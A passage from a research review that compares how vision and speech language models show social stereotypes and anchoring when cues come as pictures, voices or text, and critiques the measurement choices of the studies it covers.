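pictures: 0.39 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.195

The bias nearly quadruples, although the model's preference when it picks someone is the same. The increase matters in practice because a user would get more stereotyped answers with pictures. But it would have happened because the model answered "unknown" less often, not because its stereotypes became stronger.

The picture version also leaves out the story. A reader of the text can see that it doesn't identify the secretary. When a model is shown a picture of two people and asked "Who was the secretary?", the question may imply that the answer is in the picture. Rezaei and colleagues also tested a third version that adds a neutral description of the scene to the picture. This version is a fairer comparison with the text, although the possible answers still refer to left and right.

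Some categories are hard to draw without a stereotype. One BBQ scenario compares a person on welfare with a person who is well off. To show this, an image generator has to give the two people visible signs of poverty and wealth, which the words "on welfare" don't specify. This is less of a problem for gender and race.

How often a model says "unknown" about pictures also depends on the test. SB-Bench, another visual version of BBQ, uses real photographs. Hirota and colleagues tested several models on a sample of its questions and found "refusal" rates of 83% for GPT-5 and 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They present this as evidence that the older tests no longer work on such models. However, they counted "Unsure" as a refusal, and "Unsure" is the correct answer to a BBQ-style question that gives too little information. Some of these refusals may therefore have been unbiased answers. By the same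 count, InternVL3.5-38B refused 80% of the time, yet in *Melange* it had the largest fall of any model and answered "unknown" to only about 40% of the questions with pictures.

Missing answers also affect *ModSCAN* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to separate the two modalities. In its visual test, three open models receive two faces side by side and have to locate, for example, "the art lover". In its language test, the picture shows a painting, and the model has to classify the person who paints it as male or female. Because both tests include an image, they compare people shown as faces with people described in words, rather than images with text.

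The comparison is possible only for 14 traits, such as hobbies and possessions, because a picture of a nurse would reveal the nurse's gender. The score is the average distance from an even split between men and women. It is 0 if the model chooses both equally often for every trait and 0.5 if it always chooses the same gender for a given trait:

| Model | Faces | Words | Words, without missing answers |
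|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 0.235 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 0.256 | 0.125 | 0.245 |
| CogVLM | 0.139 | 0.233 | 0.303 |

MiniGPT-v2 shows almost the same gender bias for faces and words when missing answers are excluded. Jiang and colleagues reported roughly twice as much bias for faces, but the model often failed to give a usable answer in the language test, and they counted those cases as unbiased. Excluding missing answers barely changed any of the models' scores for faces. Overall, one model shows more gender bias for faces, one shows more for words, and one shows little difference. For race, all three models scored higher with words, but they chose between two faces in one test and among four words in the other, so the race scores aren't comparable.

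### Adding a picture to a written cue

People who send a photograph to a model often include text that reveals the same information. For example, a résumé with a photograph usually also includes a name. Two studies tested what happens when a picture is added to a written cue.

In *From Individuals to Interactions*, Xu and Wang (2025) asked six models to write stories about a man and a woman in various relationships, such as a couple or two teammates. The prompts gave the characters typical male and female first names, so the gender cue was always in the text. Each of the 1,440 prompts came with a generated picture of two people. They then repeated the test with no image and with a blank one.

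Removing the picture usually made a gap larger or smaller without reversing it. Most models used words related to warmth, as opposed to competence, more often for the woman. Removing the picture narrowed this gap from 7.9 to 2.1 percentage points for Janus-Pro-7B but widened it from 7.3 to 10.3 points for Phi-4-Multimodal.

The blank image had a stranger effect. Xu and Wang used another language model to judge which character had higher social status in each story. The score is the percentage of stories in which the man ranked higher minus the percentage in which the woman did, leaving out stories in which neither ranked higher:

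| Model | Text and picture | Text only | Text and blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +3.0 | +0.6 | +8.6 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | −2.6 | −3.9 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.9 | +3.8 | +2.0 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | −1.5 | −10.0 | +19.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −3.9 | −5.9 | +2.7 |
| GPT-4o | −13.1 | −8.4 | +1.1 |

With a blank image, all six models gave men higher status more often. In four of them, this reversed the gap between men and women. A blank image is therefore not a neutral substitute for no image.

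Several of these reversals are weaker than they look. Each score has a margin of error of at least about five points, even if all 1,440 stories had a difference in status, so the small positive scores for Phi-4, Gemini and GPT-4o are consistent with no gap. For GPT-4o, it is safer to conclude that the blank image removed most of the preference for women than that it created one for men. Janus-Pro has by far the largest reversal, but it may have written few usable stories with the blank image, because it scored exactly zero on three other measures that count words or sentences about each character.

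The score also depends on the judge. With the ordinary pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored +0.9 under the first judge and −8.8 under a second. Xu and Wang report the blank-image results only for the first judge.

Jiang and colleagues also tried a blank image, and in one case the bias persisted. LLaVA-v1.5 answered "male" every time with the picture for "loves outdoors" and 81% of the time with the blank image. Most of that bias must therefore come from something other than the picture's content.

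In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) studied photographs on résumés. They used US population statistics to create about 60,900 résumés for five occupations, with realistic combinations of age, education, experience, name and address. Four vision-language models scored images of these résumés from 0 to 100, with and without a generated headshot.

Men and women in the data differ in their qualifications, so a difference in average scores could have several causes. Yu and colleagues therefore estimate the direct effect of gender, which is the expected change in score if a woman were a man but kept her education, experience, name and address. Adding the headshot noticeably increased the size of this effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

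This suggests that a face can add to the effect of a written cue for some models and jobs. But it doesn't show how much bias the face would cause on its own, because the résumé still included the name. The direct effect is also hard to estimate. In the tests of résumés without photographs, which covered race as well as gender, a model could learn an applicant's race or gender only from details such as the name, yet a direct effect was significant in 49 of 80 cases. The estimation method groups variables with many possible values, so it may have counted part of the effect of names as direct.

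### Why the results disagree

| Study | Written cue | Visual cue | Task | Change with pictures | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamruzzaman and Kim | Label such as "a Black man" | Portrait | Predict the person's rating of a text | Gaps shrink, and one gender gap reverses | The label invites a generalization about a group |
| Li and colleagues | Description with unknown wording | Generated portrait | Sort students or recommend one | Severity grows | Refusals count as unbiased, and the portraits may convey more |
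| Hirota and colleagues | "I'm a woman" | User's photograph | Write an unrelated story | Score grows from 21.43 to 27.32 | Two different models |
| Rezaei and colleagues | Story that names both groups | Picture of two people | Say which person fits, or "unknown" | "Unknown" answers fall by 29 points | The picture version leaves out the story |
| Jiang and colleagues | "Male" or "female" | Two faces | Match a person to a trait | Gender bias is larger in one model, smaller in another and similar in the third | The tasks differ, and both include an image |
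| Xu and Wang | First names | First names and a picture | Write a story about two people | Mixed | The written cue is always there |
| Yu and colleagues | Name on a résumé | Name and a headshot | Score the applicant | Direct effect grows in 8 of 20 comparisons | The headshot is added to the name |

Differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting results, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced both kinds. It was one of the four models in which Kamruzzaman and Kim found smaller gaps with faces. But in *Melange*, it answered "unknown" 25 points less often with pictures, and Hirota and colleagues found more bias in it with photographs than in a related text-only model.

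The difference more likely comes from whether models could avoid answering. Kamruzzaman and Kim always required a rating, and the gaps they measured shrank with faces. Li and colleagues and Rezaei and colleagues allowed a neutral response, and the bias they measured grew with pictures. Both results would make sense if models are more cautious when a question names a group than when it shows a person. In text, that caution would lower the measured bias if the test allowed a neutral response, but a forced rating would still reflect the associations the label triggers.

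This can't explain every result. In *ModSCAN*, LLaVA-v1.5 had more gender bias with faces even though it almost always answered. Using a task that avoids refusals, Hirota and colleagues also found a higher score with photographs, although they compared two different models.

Whether a cue names the person's group may also matter. In all five studies that replaced words with a picture of a person, the words appear to have named the group, or the paper doesn't say how they were written. Where the words named the group, switching to a picture also replaced an explicit cue with an implicit one, and these two types of cue often give different results even in text. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) could help to separate the two changes because it keeps the structure of BBQ's written questions but replaces the names of groups with characteristics associated with them. If models also answered "unknown" less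 often to these questions, part of the fall in "unknown" answers in *Melange* would probably come from leaving the group unnamed rather than from the picture.

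## Do stereotypes grow or shrink when a person is heard instead of read?

Stereotyping can grow or shrink when a model hears a person, depending on which text cue the voice replaces. In one large test, several models stereotyped speakers more when they heard a voice than when they read a first name. In another, a model stereotyped much more when it was told that a speaker was elderly or female than when it heard the speaker. These results are compatible because a name, a stated label and a bare transcript give a model different amounts of information about a person.

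### Larger gaps with voices than with names

Holtermann and colleagues played 1,370 recordings of everyday speech to eight speech language models. Of these, 970 were of real people with British or American accents and 400 were synthetic. Each recording of a man had a counterpart in which a woman of similar age and accent said the same words. The model heard one recording at a time and chose which of two terms better described the speaker. The pairs were either adjectives, such as "logical" and "emotional", or jobs, such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant". There were 12 pairs of each kind and three wordings of the question, so each model made 49,320 choices about adjectives and as many about jobs.

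Five of the eight models had significant gaps in the stereotyped direction. For the four in the table below, the researchers also ran a text version, which gave a common male or female first name, then "says" and the transcript. The figures are log odds ratios:

| Model | Jobs, voice | Jobs, name | Adjectives, voice | Adjectives, name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
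| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

On average, the log odds ratio was higher with voices than with names, by 0.14 for jobs and 0.11 for adjectives. (The paper's text swaps these two averages.) Suppose Gemini Pro chose male-typed and female-typed jobs equally often overall. A log odds ratio of 0.63 with voices would then mean that it chose the male-typed job for about 58% of men and 42% of women. With names, the figures would be about 53% and 47%.

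GPT-4o Audio is the exception for jobs. It also consistently declined to identify a speaker's gender when asked, which Holtermann and colleagues attribute to a safeguard. The same safeguard might limit how much voices affect its other answers, although a model can refuse to name an attribute and still use it. The comparison between text and voice is harder to interpret for this model because it required an audio file. Its text version therefore came with a silent recording, and silence alone can change a model's answers.

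Models that were better at recognizing gender tended to be more biased, as the misrecognition formula predicts. Gemini Pro identified the speaker's gender correctly 99% of the time, while Voxtral, which had no significant gap, did so 53.5% of the time. But the comparison covered only seven models, and the ones that recognized gender well were typically larger and more capable.

### Changing the pitch of a voice

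Holtermann and colleagues also divided the recordings into eight equal groups by pitch. Gemini Pro chose the female-typed job for 49.9% of the recordings in the lowest group and 68.2% in the highest. This difference alone doesn't separate the effect of pitch from that of gender, because most low voices belong to men and most high voices to women.

The better evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers lowered the highest voices in steps, from a median of 219 Hz to 99 Hz, and repeated the adjective test at each step. The speaker and the words stayed the same, so only the change in sound could have affected the answers. In all eight models, the share of female-typed adjectives fell more or less steadily as the pitch fell. Gemini Pro chose them for 61% of the unaltered high voices and 47% of the lowered ones, close to its rate for naturally low voices.

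That close match is partly due to how the researchers chose the figures. For each model, they reported the step at which its answers came closest to its answers for low voices, on average about 81% of the way down. The gradual fall doesn't depend on this choice, so it is stronger evidence than the match that the sound of a voice causes the stereotyping.

The experiment can't show that pitch alone is responsible, because the software shifted every frequency in the recording, including the resonances of the vocal tract, which also differ between men and women. Even a negligible shift changed some answers, so for a fair comparison the researchers applied one to the otherwise unaltered recordings too. As the pitch fell, the models also classified fewer speakers as female, so pitch may affect the answers by changing the gender a model assigns to the speaker. In that case, a woman with a low voice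 would get answers more like those given to men.

### Small gaps when a model can only hear the attribute

*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark BASIS-Bench and tested eight models on it. In its stereotype section, a synthetic voice says an opening sentence, and the model chooses a continuation. One option fits a stereotype about the speaker and another goes against it. The gender test has 242 items, and the age test has 67 items spoken by young adult or elderly men.

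The researchers selected these items by hand from an older dataset. For example, they left out one about a company gala, in which the speaker either puts on high heels or irons a suit. A model could answer it by matching the clothes to the speaker's gender, without drawing on any belief about what women are like.

Each item appears in four conditions:

| | Attribute not stated | Attribute stated |
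|---|---|---|
| Recording | The model can only hear the speaker's age or gender | The model hears the speaker, and the prompt adds a label such as "elderly" |
| Transcript | The model has no information about the speaker | The model reads the transcript and the label |

Ambilduke and colleagues use these conditions, together with separate recognition tests, to distinguish three effects:

- The acoustic effect comes from how well a model processes different speakers. For example, it might transcribe some accents badly or fail to recognize elderly voices.
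- The backbone effect comes from the language model itself, and appears when the label is added to a transcript.
- The interaction effect is the change when a recording replaces the transcript and the label stays the same.

They measure bias with the idealized context association test (ICAT) score. If S is the percentage of stereotyped answers and A the percentage of counter-stereotyped ones, the score works out as:

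ICAT = 2 × min(S, A)

A model scores 100 if its answers split evenly between following the stereotype and going against it, and 0 if they always follow it. When Qwen3-Omni was given audio of elderly speakers and a prompt that stated their age, 85.3% of its answers were stereotyped and 14.7% went against the stereotype, so it scored 29.4.

ICAT can mislead because it doesn't compare groups. When Qwen3-Omni heard men's voices without being told the speaker's gender, it chose the male-stereotyped continuation 37.1% of the time, for an ICAT score of 74.2. Stating that the speaker was male raised these figures to 44.3% and 88.6. The model looked fairer because it had initially favored the other option, and the label moved its answers toward the stereotype and closer to an even split.

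A bias gap avoids this problem. The continuation that fits the stereotype for women goes against it for men, so we can subtract the share of men who get the female-typed continuation from the share of women who do. The same works for age. Averaging the published percentages over the eight models gives these gaps, in percentage points:

| Input | Gender gap | Age gap |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, not stated | 0 | −3 |
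| Recording, not stated | 2 | −1 |
| Recording, stated | 9 | 28 |
| Transcript, stated | 16 | 30 |

The first row should be zero because a transcript without a label is the same whoever is speaking. The −3 for age shows roughly how noisy the test is, and is probably there because the young and elderly voices don't cover exactly the same items.

Hearing the speaker therefore made almost no difference on average, but stating the attribute made a large difference. The gender gap was also smaller when the label came with the voice than when it came with a transcript, so the voice did not reinforce the stereotype that the label triggered.

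### Recognizing an attribute without using it

One reason for a small gap is that the model didn't recognize the attribute. Ambilduke and colleagues checked this by asking each model whether the speakers were young or elderly. The table compares four models, with gaps in percentage points:

| Model | Elderly speakers recognized | Young speakers recognized | Age gap, heard only | Age gap, heard and stated |
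|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral | 13% | 86% | 0 | 38 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 88% | 75% | 0 | 52 |
| MOSS-Audio | 96% | 58% | 0 | 29 |

Voxtral labeled most speakers as young, whatever their age. Its average recognition rate was about 50%, so the misrecognition formula predicts that the voice alone will produce no gap. Voxtral looked fair when given only the voice, but it stereotyped heavily when given the speaker's age.

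Misrecognition can't explain the result for Qwen3-Omni, which recognized the cue correctly about 82% of the time on average. By the formula, it should have kept about 63% of its 52-point gap, or 33 points, but no gap remained. It could identify an elderly voice when asked, but this barely affected which continuation it chose.

The prompt may explain some of this difference. Stating that the speaker is elderly could suggest to the model that age matters to the task, even without an instruction to use it. Ambilduke and colleagues don't report a test with an irrelevant label, which would show how much the models react to being told anything about the speaker.

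Another part of the benchmark suggests that models have more general difficulty acting on what they hear. The prompt told them to adapt to the speaker's voice and choose between two answers, such as the men's and women's versions of a product. They chose correctly for 76% of female speakers but only 39% of male speakers. If the models had ignored the voice, these two figures would add up to about 100%, and they add up to only 115%. When the prompt stated the speaker's gender, most models were right more than 90% of the time.

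### Why the two studies disagree

The different text versions account for part of the disagreement:

| What the model reads | What it reveals about gender | Result when the model hears a voice instead |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | Nothing | The average gap goes from 0 to 2 points |
| Transcript with a first name | Gender, if the model infers it from the name | The gap for jobs grows in three of four models |
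| Transcript with a stated label | Gender | The average gap falls from 16 points to 2 |

Ambilduke and colleagues conclude that much of the stereotyping comes from the backbone, partly because results for recordings and transcripts were similar when neither had a label. But a transcript with no label contains no cue, so that comparison measures only how much the voice adds to the words, not whether a bias carries over from text. The comparison with a stated label does test whether it carries over, and the gap nearly disappeared in that case.

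Holtermann and colleagues compared two implicit cues, names and voices, which is a fairer test of modality in one respect, but they don't report how often the models recognized gender from the names. If the voices were clearer cues than the names, the larger gaps might not have much to do with sound. A text version that said "a woman" would help settle this.

The tasks also differed. A model deciding whether a speaker is a lawyer or a legal assistant from a sentence about something else has almost no evidence except the voice. A model choosing a continuation can ignore the voice and pick the one that better follows the opening sentence.

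Voxtral is the only model that both studies tested. In both, its accuracy at identifying a speaker's gender was close to chance, and neither study found a gender gap when Voxtral received voice input. Holtermann and colleagues found their largest gaps in the Gemini models and Qwen2-Audio, which Ambilduke and colleagues did not test.

### Open-ended answers

The same models can look much more biased on other tasks. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with recordings of real people. The gender test used 91 actors saying the same 12 sentences in different emotional tones. The models then did one of five tasks: suggest hobbies for the speaker, write a story for them, judge them as a luxury-store customer, cast them in a show, or review them as a job candidate.

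Another language model extracted details such as hobbies and occupations from the answers. With two groups, the score that Lin and colleagues use simplifies to:

score = 100 × ½ × Σ |share among men − share among women|

The sum runs over all the different answers. If a model suggested hiking to 60% of men and 40% of women, and baking to everyone else, the score would be 20. The average scores for gender were:

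| Task | Average over 12 models | DeSTA2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest hobbies | 14.0 | 45.9 |
| Write a story | 12.1 | 19.4 |
| Judge a customer | 10.6 | 28.8 |
| Cast an actor | 6.1 | 22.2 |
| Review a candidate | 1.9 | 7.1 |

DeSTA2.5 was the most biased model overall. It suggested cooking and yoga more often to women, and hiking and martial arts more often to men. Under Lin and colleagues' formula, a score of 46 means that the distributions of answers for the two groups overlap by more than half, although they say the answers barely overlap.

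DeSTA2.5 was also tested in BASIS-Bench, where its gender gap was only about 4 points when it heard the speaker. With only two possible answers, the *VIBE* score is the size of the difference in percentage points, so the two figures are roughly comparable. The model evidently detects gender from voices and can use it in its answers, but the continuation test did little to prompt this. The difference in task therefore probably explains much of the disagreement between Holtermann and colleagues and Ambilduke and colleagues.

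The low scores for candidate reviews don't necessarily mean that a model is unbiased, because most models described nearly everyone as moderately competent and deserving average pay, which leaves little room for a difference between groups. *VIBE* also has no text version, so it can't show whether voices produce more bias than written cues.

### Accents

Lin and colleagues also tested accents, using recordings of 406 people with six different first languages reading the same English paragraph. The average scores were similar to those for gender, but only 19 of 60 model-task combinations were statistically significant, compared with 53 of 60 for gender. Each language had only about 68 speakers with one recording each, and chance differences between small groups raise this kind of score. But the results are not just noise, because the models ranked in a similar order (rank correlation 0.76)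 on a second collection of recordings with different sentences and a partly different set of languages.

A model can also give worse advice to people with certain accents while remaining polite to all of them. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), judges compared responses to different accents in pairs. Responses to Eastern European accents won only 31.6% of the comparisons and lost to the responses to every other accent. But when judges compared respectfulness, 88% of the comparisons were ties.

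A model may give some speakers less helpful answers because it misunderstands their accents more often, rather than because it stereotypes them. Ambilduke and colleagues would count this as an acoustic effect. In their tests, DeSTA2.5 lost more accuracy than the other models when transcribing and answering accented speech. The speaker gets worse help in either case, but better speech recognition would fix only the misunderstanding.

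### When the question is not about the speaker

A speaker's voice can also affect answers about other people. *VoiceBBQ* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2025) turned the stories from BBQ into speech, using 16 synthetic voices that were male or female and American or British. In a story about two job applicants, for example, the speaker is neither applicant. The questions and possible answers remained in writing.

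LLaMA-Omni's answers changed significantly with the speaker's gender on questions about gender, race and socioeconomic status, and with the speaker's accent on questions about gender and socioeconomic status. Qwen2-Audio's answers did not change significantly with either. When the story gave enough information to answer the question, switching between male and female voices moved the bias score on socioeconomic status by 5.3 points for LLaMA-Omni and 0.0 for Qwen2-Audio.

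Choi and colleagues had expected the voice to have limited influence on LLaMA-Omni, because its encoder was frozen while the model learned to handle speech. After finding the opposite, they suggest that the frozen encoder passes on the speaker's characteristics unchanged, while joint training led Qwen2-Audio to dampen them. This explanation remains a guess because it rests on only two models.

The study describes LLaMA-Omni as amplifying gender and accent bias, but the scores don't clearly support this. In the usual BBQ scoring, a negative value means answers go against the stereotype, and all the study's main scores are negative. The results show that the voice changes LLaMA-Omni's answers, but don't show that it makes them more stereotyped.

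The ranking is also the reverse of the one Holtermann and colleagues found, where Qwen2-Audio had a clear gap and LLaMA-Omni2 had none. They used a newer version of LLaMA-Omni, and they asked about the speaker. A model could stereotype speakers without letting a narrator's voice affect its view of other people.

Another study of the LLaMA-Omni family supports the result for the newer version. Choi, Seol and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic-Based Gender Differentiation in Speech-Aware Language Models*, asked six of these models the same questions in male and female synthetic voices. On questions with stereotyped answer options, the answers to the two voices overlapped by 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 means identical. But five of the six models significantly favored male-typed options whichever voice was used. This preference is not a bias gap, though someone who tested only male voices could easily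 mistake it for a response to the speaker's gender.

*VoiceBBQ* also includes each speech model's text backbone, so its results for speech can be compared with text. When a story didn't contain the answer, both speech models answered "unknown" more often than their backbones in all 11 categories of question. Rezaei and colleagues found the opposite with pictures, which, unlike the recordings, didn't preserve the whole story.

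Some of the extra "unknown" answers may reflect poor comprehension. When the story contained the answer, LLaMA-Omni was less accurate than its backbone in every category. On age questions, accuracy fell from 79% for the backbone to 54% for LLaMA-Omni. The speech models had also received further training, so the change isn't necessarily due to hearing the story rather than reading it.

### When the words override the voice

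In all of these tests, the researchers know the speaker's gender, but the model may judge it partly from what the person is talking about. Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Voice or Stereotype?*, wrote 90 first-person passages in English, Spanish and Mandarin on male-typed, neutral or female-typed topics. None of them stated the speaker's gender. A male and a female synthetic voice read each passage, and five models had to name the speaker's gender in one word. They were wrong this often:

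| Model | Topic fits the voice | Neutral topic | Topic clashes, English | Topic clashes, Spanish | Topic clashes, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 2% | 29% | 100% | 85% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Live | 0% | 3% | 20% | 55% | 50% |
| Step-Audio 2 | 3% | 27% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Kimi-Audio | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36% | 48% | 55% | 44% | 75% |

Each step from a male-typed to a neutral to a female-typed topic multiplied the odds that a model answered "female" by a factor ranging from 1.7 (GLM-4-Voice) to 24 (Gemini). The topic also influenced whether the models wrote "he" or "she" when summarizing a passage.

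Liu and colleagues argue that the models must be able to hear gender because they rarely make mistakes when topic and voice agree. But a model that ignored the voice would also be right in those cases. The neutral passages are a better test. Gemini was wrong about only 3% of them, so it clearly can use the voice, and the topic still overrode it in many of the clashing passages. GPT-4o Audio was wrong about 29%, so it may rely much less on the voice to begin with. (It answered most of these questions, although it had consistently declined to identify gender for Holtermann and colleagues. The two studies used different prompts and possibly different versions of the model.)

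In any test that compares voices, a difference in answers could come entirely from the words if the men talk about engineering and the women talk about childcare. Having men and women say the same things prevents this, but the topic can still affect how often the model recognizes a speaker's gender. A model that recognizes women reliably from neutral sentences might mistake many of them for men when they talk about engineering, which would shrink the measured gap.

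### How far synthetic voices limit the findings

Most of these studies used synthetic voices, which make it easy to hold the words constant. *VIBE* used only real speakers, and about 70% of the recordings in the test by Holtermann and colleagues were of real speakers too. The finding that models stereotype speakers by gender therefore doesn't depend on artificial speech. The evidence that models detect a speaker's age without changing their responses is less secure, because it comes entirely from synthetic voices.

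A synthetic voice may signal an attribute more clearly than a typical person's voice, or less convincingly. In *VoiceBBQ*, separate software recognized all the female recordings as female and 93% of the male ones as male. We have no similar check of whether the elderly voices in BASIS-Bench sound like real elderly people. If they don't, the recognition rates for age, and perhaps the small gaps, may reflect the voices more than the models.

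The small number of voices also limits these findings. Liu and colleagues used one male and one female voice per language, so a peculiarity of either voice could look like an effect of gender. This is less of a problem for their main result, which compares different topics read by the same voice. The 935,872 recordings in *VoiceBBQ* come from just 16 voices, and more stories read by the same voices wouldn't fix that.

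*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) cloned the voices of three real people with American, British and Indian accents and used them to ask 400 knowledge questions. The pattern of results closely matched the one from ordinary synthetic speech. This is somewhat reassuring, but cloned speech is still synthetic, and a knowledge question gives a model little opportunity to stereotype the person asking it.

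## Do anchoring, framing and priming work through images?

Numbers, colors and unrelated pictures can all change a vision-language model's answers. A score written on a photograph pulls a model's own rating toward it, and pictures of selfish behavior make most models slightly less cooperative in a game. But these studies rarely gave the same models the same cue in writing, so they can't show whether an effect found in text keeps its direction or strength in images. There appears to be no published test that compares gain and loss framing in text with the same framing in images.

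### What tests in text show

Irrelevant numbers, called anchors, move models' estimates in text. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) put a sentence about a slot machine before each of 100 factual questions with numerical answers. The sentence contained a low anchor, a high anchor or, as a control, a string of X's. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose from nine answers that ran from the low anchor to the high one. The low anchor moved the average answer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct down by 14% of that range, and the high anchor moved it up by 20%. If the anchors are 15 and 49 days, a shift of 20% is about 7 days. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the shifts were only 6% and 2%. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) also found that estimates mostly moved toward the anchor in six small, older models, though by very different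 amounts. Neither study covers the strongest current models.

Framing effects in text can be much larger. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave models choices like Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. All six models chose the safe option less often under loss wording than under gain wording, by between 27 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 79 (Llama 4 Maverick). GPT-4.1 chose it every time under gain wording and 38% of the time under loss wording. The models had to answer directly, which matters because Chandramouli and Gernand cite an earlier comparison of 20 models in which reasoning models were not sensitive to the frame. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on medical, financial, career and legal decisions, describing the same odds as,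 for example, a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of not succeeding. The wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases, but it reversed a "yes" or a "no" in only 0.63%. The other changes were to or from "uncertain".

### A score written on a photograph

*Don't Look at the Numbers* (Shalankin, 2026) is the most detailed study of anchoring through images. It uses 700 street photographs from 14 cities, with the sentence "Rate this image as X/10" drawn onto each one in black letters on a white background. Each photograph appeared with X set to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which gave 4,200 pictures. Six vision-language models rated the visual appeal of each picture from 0 to 10.

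The main measure is η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in ratings that the anchor explains:

η² = variation between the average ratings for the different anchors / total variation in ratings

The anchoring measure is 0 if the anchor makes no difference to the average rating and 1 if the anchor alone determines every rating. It ranged from 0.18 for Gemma-4-E4B to 0.77 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

A high η² doesn't always mean a large shift, because η² also depends on how much a model's ratings vary for other reasons. If a model rates most streets as about equally appealing, even a modest shift explains much of the total variation. One model in the study had an η² of 0.63 and an average shift of 1.36 points, while another had a lower η² of 0.44 and a larger shift of 1.60.

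When Qwen3-VL-8B answered without reasoning first, it rated all 700 photographs at exactly the anchor given in the text if that anchor was 2, 4, 6 or 8. The anchor of 8 raised its average rating by 3.37 points, so it must have rated the clean photographs about 4.6 on average. The anchor of 0 lowered the average by 3.99 points, to about 0.6, so the model followed that anchor closely but did not always copy it.

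The other models' ratings shifted less. MiniCPM-V-4 lowered its ratings by 1.93 points when the text was 0 and raised them by 1.04 when it was 8. Shalankin compared three models' ratings with those they gave clean photographs, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and all 36 average shifts were statistically significant.

Drawing text on a photograph also covers part of it, which might make the street look worse. To check this, Shalankin blurred and compressed the photographs and had Qwen3-VL-4B rate them again. The paper describes the anchors' effect as 2.5 times that of severe damage to the image. But that ratio compares the anchors' average shift of 2.09 points with an average of 0.85 for blur and compression, which seems to include the milder versions. The heaviest blur alone lowered ratings by 2.15 points, about as much as the anchors moved them. Better evidence that the number itself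 matters is that a 2 and an 8 shift the rating in opposite directions, even though they cover about the same amount of the photograph.

### Other wordings and step-by-step reasoning

"Rate this image as 8/10" reads like an instruction. A model that answers 8 may be obeying it, which is a different problem from letting an irrelevant number influence its judgment. Shalankin therefore tried three other wordings on three of the models:

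| Text on the photograph | How a model might take it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Rate this image as X/10" | As an instruction | Ratings move toward the number |
| "Score: X/10" | As a finished answer | Strongest effect, and Qwen3-VL-4B copies the 8 exactly |
| "Another person rated this X/10" | As someone's opinion | Generally the weakest effect |
| "X/10" | As a bare score | No significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B |

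The effect doesn't depend on an explicit instruction, because "Score: X/10", which gives no instruction, had the strongest effect. But the models had to return a field called "score", so the picture seemed to already contain the answer. Another person's rating is also evidence of how attractive a street is, so a model could reasonably take it into account.

None of the four wordings is as clearly irrelevant as a number from a slot machine. A street photograph could easily include a number that irrelevant, such as a bus route or house number. If a model rated a street higher because the bus was number 8 instead of number 2, it would be neither obeying an instruction nor using useful information.

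Reasoning step by step made ratings of clean photographs more stable when the experimental setup changed, but ratings of pictures with text on them still followed the anchors. Shalankin describes the correlations as substantial in both modes but doesn't say how much they differed.

### Where the number becomes readable inside the model

Shalankin also looked at the internal vectors of the five models that ran on local hardware. At each of a model's processing layers, Shalankin trained a simple classifier to identify from the vectors which of the six numbers was on the photograph. A second tool predicted the model's rating of the clean photograph from the vectors at that layer.

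| Model | Layers | Number fully readable by layer | Rating easiest to predict at layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37 | 14 | 21 |
| MiniCPM-V-4 | 33 | 12 | 16 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 43 | 12 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 33 | 12 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 36 | 34 | 34 |

In four of the five models, the layers that read the number are not the best ones for predicting quality. The paper concludes that this is true of all five, but both results for Gemma-3-4B point to layer 34.

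"Quality" here means the model's own rating, since no people rated the photographs. Later layers predict the model's answer better, which isn't surprising because they are closer to it. If a classifier can find the number at some layer, the information is present there, but the model may not use it there.

In Qwen3-VL-4B, the vectors for the same photograph with and without text were fairly similar at layer 6 (0.87, where 1 means they point the same way). Their similarity fell to 0.10 at layer 7, where the classifier could first identify the number reliably. In the two Gemma models, the similarity was above 0.95 within the first two layers, yet the text still changed their ratings, so a small difference in the vectors can evidently shift an answer.

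### What a test of carry-over would need

The anchor in this study is rendered text, meaning words drawn into an image. The study therefore shows that a written number can anchor a model through its image input. It doesn't show whether the effect is as strong as with a text prompt, because no version of the experiment gave the model the same sentence as text.

Comparing the results with those of Owusu and colleagues can't fill that gap. To put the two studies on one scale, we can calculate how much of the difference between two anchors appears in the answers:

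share = (average answer with high anchor − average answer with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For Qwen3-VL-8B with the anchors 2 and 8, the share is (8 − 2)/(8 − 2) = 1. For MiniCPM-V-4 with the anchors 0 and 8, it is (1.04 + 1.93)/8, or about 0.37. In the text study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's shifts of 14% and 20% give a share of about 0.34.

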